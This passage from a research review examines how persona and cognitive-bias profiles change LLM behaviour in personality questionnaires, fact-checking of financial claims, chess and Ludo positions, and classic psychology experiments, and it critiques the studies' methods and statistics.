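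When the models answered the questionnaire again as the invented people, the exaggeration seemed to change the intended trait and little else. With neuroticism set to its maximum of 6, GPT-4o's characters averaged 5.96 on that trait, and their other scores barely changed. But the models could have recovered the scores by copying, because the descriptions often repeated the questionnaire almost word for word.

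The invented people also changed in ways that the questionnaire didn't measure. With maximum psychoticism, the share of non-binary characters rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Llama 3.1 70B's characters became mostly male atheists. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking psychoticism to non-binary identity, and they warn that the models may be presenting non-binary identities as disorders. Maximum neuroticism had smaller effects, such as raising the share of women among Claude's characters from 88% to 98%.

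These additions could influence decisions. In the study of profiles and lotteries, Llama3-8B classified nearly all women as risk-averse. If a model treats a neurotic profile as a woman's, some of the resulting caution could come from a gender stereotype. Researchers could test for this by stating the same age, gender and politics in every profile and changing only the personality.

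## Profiles tested on fact-checking, chess and classic psychology experiments

A loss-averse investor and a careless one who know the same facts should agree on whether a news claim is true, so fact-checking can serve as an invariance test for bias profiles. In *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 22 models judge financial claims with and without a profile. Many of the profiles made the models worse at recognizing true claims, although the biases they described gave no reason to expect this.

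### Financial claims and an investor's profile

The benchmark, called MFMD-Scen, has 144 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, 121 false and 23 true. One of the true claims is that McDonald's and the K-pop band BTS announced a joint meal in 2021. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate the English claims into Chinese, Greek and Bengali, and native speakers checked the translations. The models tested, none of them current, ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All ran at a temperature of zero.

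The profiles combine three roles (retail investor, finance professional and company owner) with five biases. Each combination has an explicit version and an implicit one that is supposed to suggest the bias through a story. For example, in the implicit version for herding, the retail investor once made a profit by following friends into an unfamiliar investment. Now the same friends are investing in a new company that many people are discussing online.

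Liu and colleagues measure accuracy with the F1 score. For true claims, it is

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of true claims the model accepts, b the number of false claims it accepts and c the number of true claims it rejects. A perfect score is 1. Without a profile, the models averaged 0.897 on false claims and 0.489 on true ones.

The table shows how the implicit profiles changed the score for true claims in English. The first number is the average change across the models, and the number in brackets is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction.

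| Profile | Retail investor | Professional | Company owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | −0.061 (0.106) | −0.079 (0.099) | −0.099 (0.147) |
| Loss-averse | −0.026 (0.095) | −0.022 (0.082) | −0.040 (0.098) |
| Herding | −0.184 (0.214) | −0.176 (0.197) | −0.084 (0.125) |
| Anchoring | −0.138 (0.174) | +0.011 (0.105) | −0.121 (0.134) |
| Confirmation-biased | +0.007 (0.089) | +0.020 (0.099) | +0.002 (0.089) |

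There are so few true claims that one answer can noticeably change a model's score. A model that accepts 12 true claims and 12 false ones scores 0.51, but it would score 0.48 if it rejected one more true claim. The average effect of the loss-averse profiles is therefore equivalent to about one claim per model, and that of the herding retail investor profile to about five.

The scores for false claims changed by only 0.02 to 0.03 on average, but this isn't good evidence of stability. A model that called every claim false would score 0.913 on false claims, which is better than the average model did without a profile. Some models came close to this. Under the implicit herding profile for retail investors, five models recognized none of the true claims. Four of these were versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and they scored 0.909 on false claims. That score fits a model that answers "false" to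 143 of 144 claims, when the remaining claim is also false. This behavior closely resembles the action collapse in the trading experiments, and it slightly raised the score for false claims in three of the four models.

The more capable models' scores changed less. Under the same profile, GPT-5-mini's score on true claims fell by 0.07, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by 0.03. But a score can stay steady while individual answers change, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out. GPT-4.1's score fell by only 0.01 under that profile, but in one set of examples the model accepted a genuine Joe Biden quotation about Israel without a profile and rejected it under seven of the 15 profiles.

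### Would the biases justify these changes?

The lower scores under these profiles are off-target effects, because none of the biases explains them. Herding would justify a change if the prompt included other people's opinions of the claim, but the profile describes enthusiasm for a company's shares, which is irrelevant to whether McDonald's worked with BTS. Trust in online opinion should also make a model more likely to accept claims that circulate online, yet most of the models became less likely to accept them. Loss aversion affects choices between outcomes, and these questions have no stakes. Overconfidence should increase certainty in either answer. A share's past high can anchor estimates of its price but has no bearing on whether a news story is true.

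Confirmation bias is the exception, because it is a bias in how people judge claims. An investor who admires a company would be expected to accept good news about it too easily and resist bad news. But the profiles refer only to "this company" or "X company", so there is usually nothing to confirm. A better test would name a company and present equally plausible good and bad news about it.

Some of the skepticism could come from ambiguity in the prompt, which asks the models to take the scenario into account but doesn't specify whether to answer as the investor or advise the investor. An adviser might well become more suspicious after hearing that a client follows friends into investments and that a stock is suddenly popular online. If the models responded this way, the herding profile made them more cautious on the investor's behalf, which is nearly the opposite of simulating a herding investor.

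The comparison also lacks a profile with a role and no bias. The company owner profile labelled "confirmation bias" comes close by accident, because it describes only someone "managing a stable but mature business". It still changed the models' scores on true claims by an average of 0.073. The implicit version, which replaces "managing" with "overseeing", changed them by an average of 0.089. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.099 above its baseline with the first wording and 0.046 below it with the second. Changes of this size are therefore weak evidence of a bias. The herding profiles for investors and professionals had clearly larger effects, at least in their implicit versions.

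The differences between languages are hard to interpret for the same reason. Among the explicit company owner profiles, herding had the largest effect in English, anchoring in Chinese, and loss aversion in Greek and Bengali. Liu and colleagues suggest that explicit profiles may amplify cues specific to a language or culture. In English, however, the average change was 0.127 for herding and 0.124 for loss aversion, so a few different answers could have reversed the order.

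### Chess moves from the same position

A profile could also change how a model explains a decision without changing the decision. *Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?* tested this with 800 model calls on 199 chess positions. The model chose a move in each position under a neutral prompt and under three profiles: an aggressive player, a defensive player, and a beginner who judges moves by the value of the pieces won or lost. Every prompt listed the legal moves.

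Fixed positions test a profile better than whole games because the board is identical and only the prompt differs. In a whole game, a single different move changes the positions that follow, so comparing an aggressive player's tenth move with a neutral player's reveals little about the profile. The result of a game also mixes style with skill. The drawback of fixed positions is that a single move can't show whether a player is following a plan, such as giving up a pawn now for an attack later.

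The aggressive player chose the same move as the neutral one in 26.0% of positions, the defensive player in 17.0% and the beginner in 29.5%. Some of the differences could be random, since many positions have several reasonable moves. Running the neutral prompt twice on each position would show how many. But random variation alone should affect all three profiles about equally, and the gap between 17.0% and 29.5% is unlikely to arise by chance with about 200 positions. So the profiles evidently changed some decisions as well as the explanations.

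The direction of the changes was less reliable. The aggressive player had the highest score for attacking moves, as expected, but its moves were less accurate than the neutral player's. The defensive player made the best moves overall, with 70.5% rated good or best by a program that searched four moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately). That rating measures skill rather than defensiveness. It would be useful to add positions where one move wins at once, because players of every style should choose it.

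*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) used the same method with Ludo, a dice game in which players race four pieces around a board and can send an opponent's piece back to the start by landing on it. The paper tested six models on 480 fixed positions, both without a profile and with aggressive, greedy, safe and unforgiving profiles. Most scores were between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 means the behavior fully matched the profile. The greedy profile worked best overall, and Jain and Kumar think this is because it gave a concrete goal, to advance toward home. This makes it closer to an instruction than to a description of a player.

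Telling Claude 3.5 Haiku to play safely seemed to have the opposite effect. When it could either capture a piece or move to a protected square, it captured 66% of the time without a profile and 88% of the time with the instruction to play safely. Jain and Kumar treat this as a paradox. But their search program, which looks ahead over possible dice rolls, captured 98% of the time in these positions, so capturing was usually the stronger move. The model may have treated removing an opponent's piece as the safer choice, which an experimenter who defines safety as moving to a protected square would count as a failure.

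### When the profile fixes the answer

A preprint from August 2026 reports seven classic psychology experiments on language models, with 41,904 answers in total. The prompts either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and used either the textbook material or invented material with the same structure. The models had either no profile or a one-sentence profile describing a warm, cooperative person who values group harmony or a skeptic who is comfortable disagreeing. The conformity experiment used three models, but the other main results come only from gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

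The preprint uses the term "persona dominance" for cases where the profile fixes the answer and the experimental manipulation makes no difference. In its example, an experiment on reciprocity, another agent asks the model for a burdensome favor. In some runs, that agent has already done the model an unrequested favor. People are more likely to agree if they have received something. With the agreeable profile, the model agreed 100% of the time whether or not it had received a favor, and with the skeptical profile it almost never agreed. Averaging the two profiles would suggest a moderate agent, which neither profile produced.

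The first favor may still have influenced the model despite these results. Suppose that, without a profile, the model agrees half the time, and that receiving a favor triples the odds, raising the rate to 75%. If the agreeable profile multiplies the odds by 1,000, the model agrees 99.9% of the time without the favor and 99.97% with it. The favor has the same effect on the odds, but no experiment of ordinary size could detect it. Researchers could test whether the favor still matters by making the request more demanding until the agreeable agent refuses about half the time.

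The favor may also have had no effect for the profile to hide. Without a profile, it multiplied agreement by 1.23 in one version of the experiment and by 0.77 in another. The preprint is right that the profile overwhelmed the manipulation, but it hasn't shown that gpt-oss-120B would otherwise return favors.

The profiles mattered less in some tasks than in others. In the anchoring experiment, the model's knowledge affected its answers far more than its profile did. Whichever profile it had, the model gave its own answers to general knowledge questions and ignored the anchor. When the question concerned an invented quantity, its estimates followed the anchor almost completely under every profile, which is reasonable when the anchor is the only information available.

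Conformity depended on both the profile and the prompt. Each model had to match lines by length after several scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer. With no profile, Llama 3.3 70B almost never followed them. With the agreeable profile and a prompt that named the experiment, it followed them 46% of the time on the textbook lines but only 4% of the time on an equivalent task with invented symbols. A general tendency to conform should have carried over better, so the model was probably reproducing a known result from its training data. Gpt-oss-120B's rate fell only from 97% to 86%, which fits a more general tendency. It sometimes gave the correct length and then chose the group's answer anyway, so it had not simply misjudged the lines.

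The skeptical profile mentions neither gains nor risk, but it changed how the model responded to framing. When the prompt named the experiment and included no profile, the model chose the sure option 62 percentage points more often when the wording emphasized gains than when it emphasized losses. With the skeptical profile, this difference reversed to −32 points. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model almost always chose the sure option without a profile, whatever the wording, but only about half the time with the skeptical one. On the textbook scenario, the framing effect was close to zero in both cases, so a framing score alone would not show that change. On the invented scenario, the skeptical profile also produced a reversed effect of −14 points.

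In another task, the model had to divide points between members of two groups. Without a profile, gpt-oss-120B refused in up to 24% of cases, apparently because the task resembled discrimination. Both profiles sharply reduced refusals, even though they describe opposite characters. Similarly, all five personality profiles made GPT-4o reject nearly every student. Having any profile may matter more here than what it describes, which could be tested with a profile containing only a name.

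Some of the preprint's conclusions are stronger than its data support. It says the skeptical profile eliminated conformity in all three models, but two of them conformed less than 1% of the time without a profile, so there was almost no conformity to eliminate. It also says refusals were 5 to 12 times more common without a profile, but in one condition the rates were 10.0% and 3.8%. The framing results come from one textbook scenario and one invented one, each repeated about 160 times per wording. Repetition makes the percentages precise for those two scenarios, but it can't show that other scenarios would give the same result. The preprint acknowledges that its profiles overlap with the behavior it measures. Telling a model that it values group harmony is close to telling it to agree, and persona dominance in the reciprocity experiment may be no more than this overlap.

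### When simulated people all answer alike

The preprint's other warning is about "population collapse", where repeated runs of one model stand in for a population but give nearly the same answers. Its example is the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Each agent stated a preference and estimated the percentage of others who shared it. Compared with the agents' actual choices, the estimates were 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points too low, the reverse of the human effect.

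This can happen even when the model's picture of people is accurate. Suppose that 95 of 100 agents prefer tea and five prefer coffee, and that each estimates that 75% of others share their preference. The tea drinkers' estimates are 20 points too low and the coffee drinkers' are 70 points too high, for an average error of −15.5 points. Against a human population in which 60% prefer tea, the tea drinkers' estimates are 15 points too high and the coffee drinkers' are 35 points too high, for an average error of +16 points, so the same answers now look like an overestimate instead of an underestimate.

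The preprint therefore treats its result as an artifact and recommends comparing the estimates with an outside population. The problem affects any measure that depends on how much the simulated people vary, including the share of traders who side with a majority. Giving the agents different profiles can produce clusters instead of the variety found among people, as in the foraging game. With equal numbers of this preprint's two profiles, half the agents in the reciprocity experiment would always agree and the other half almost never would.
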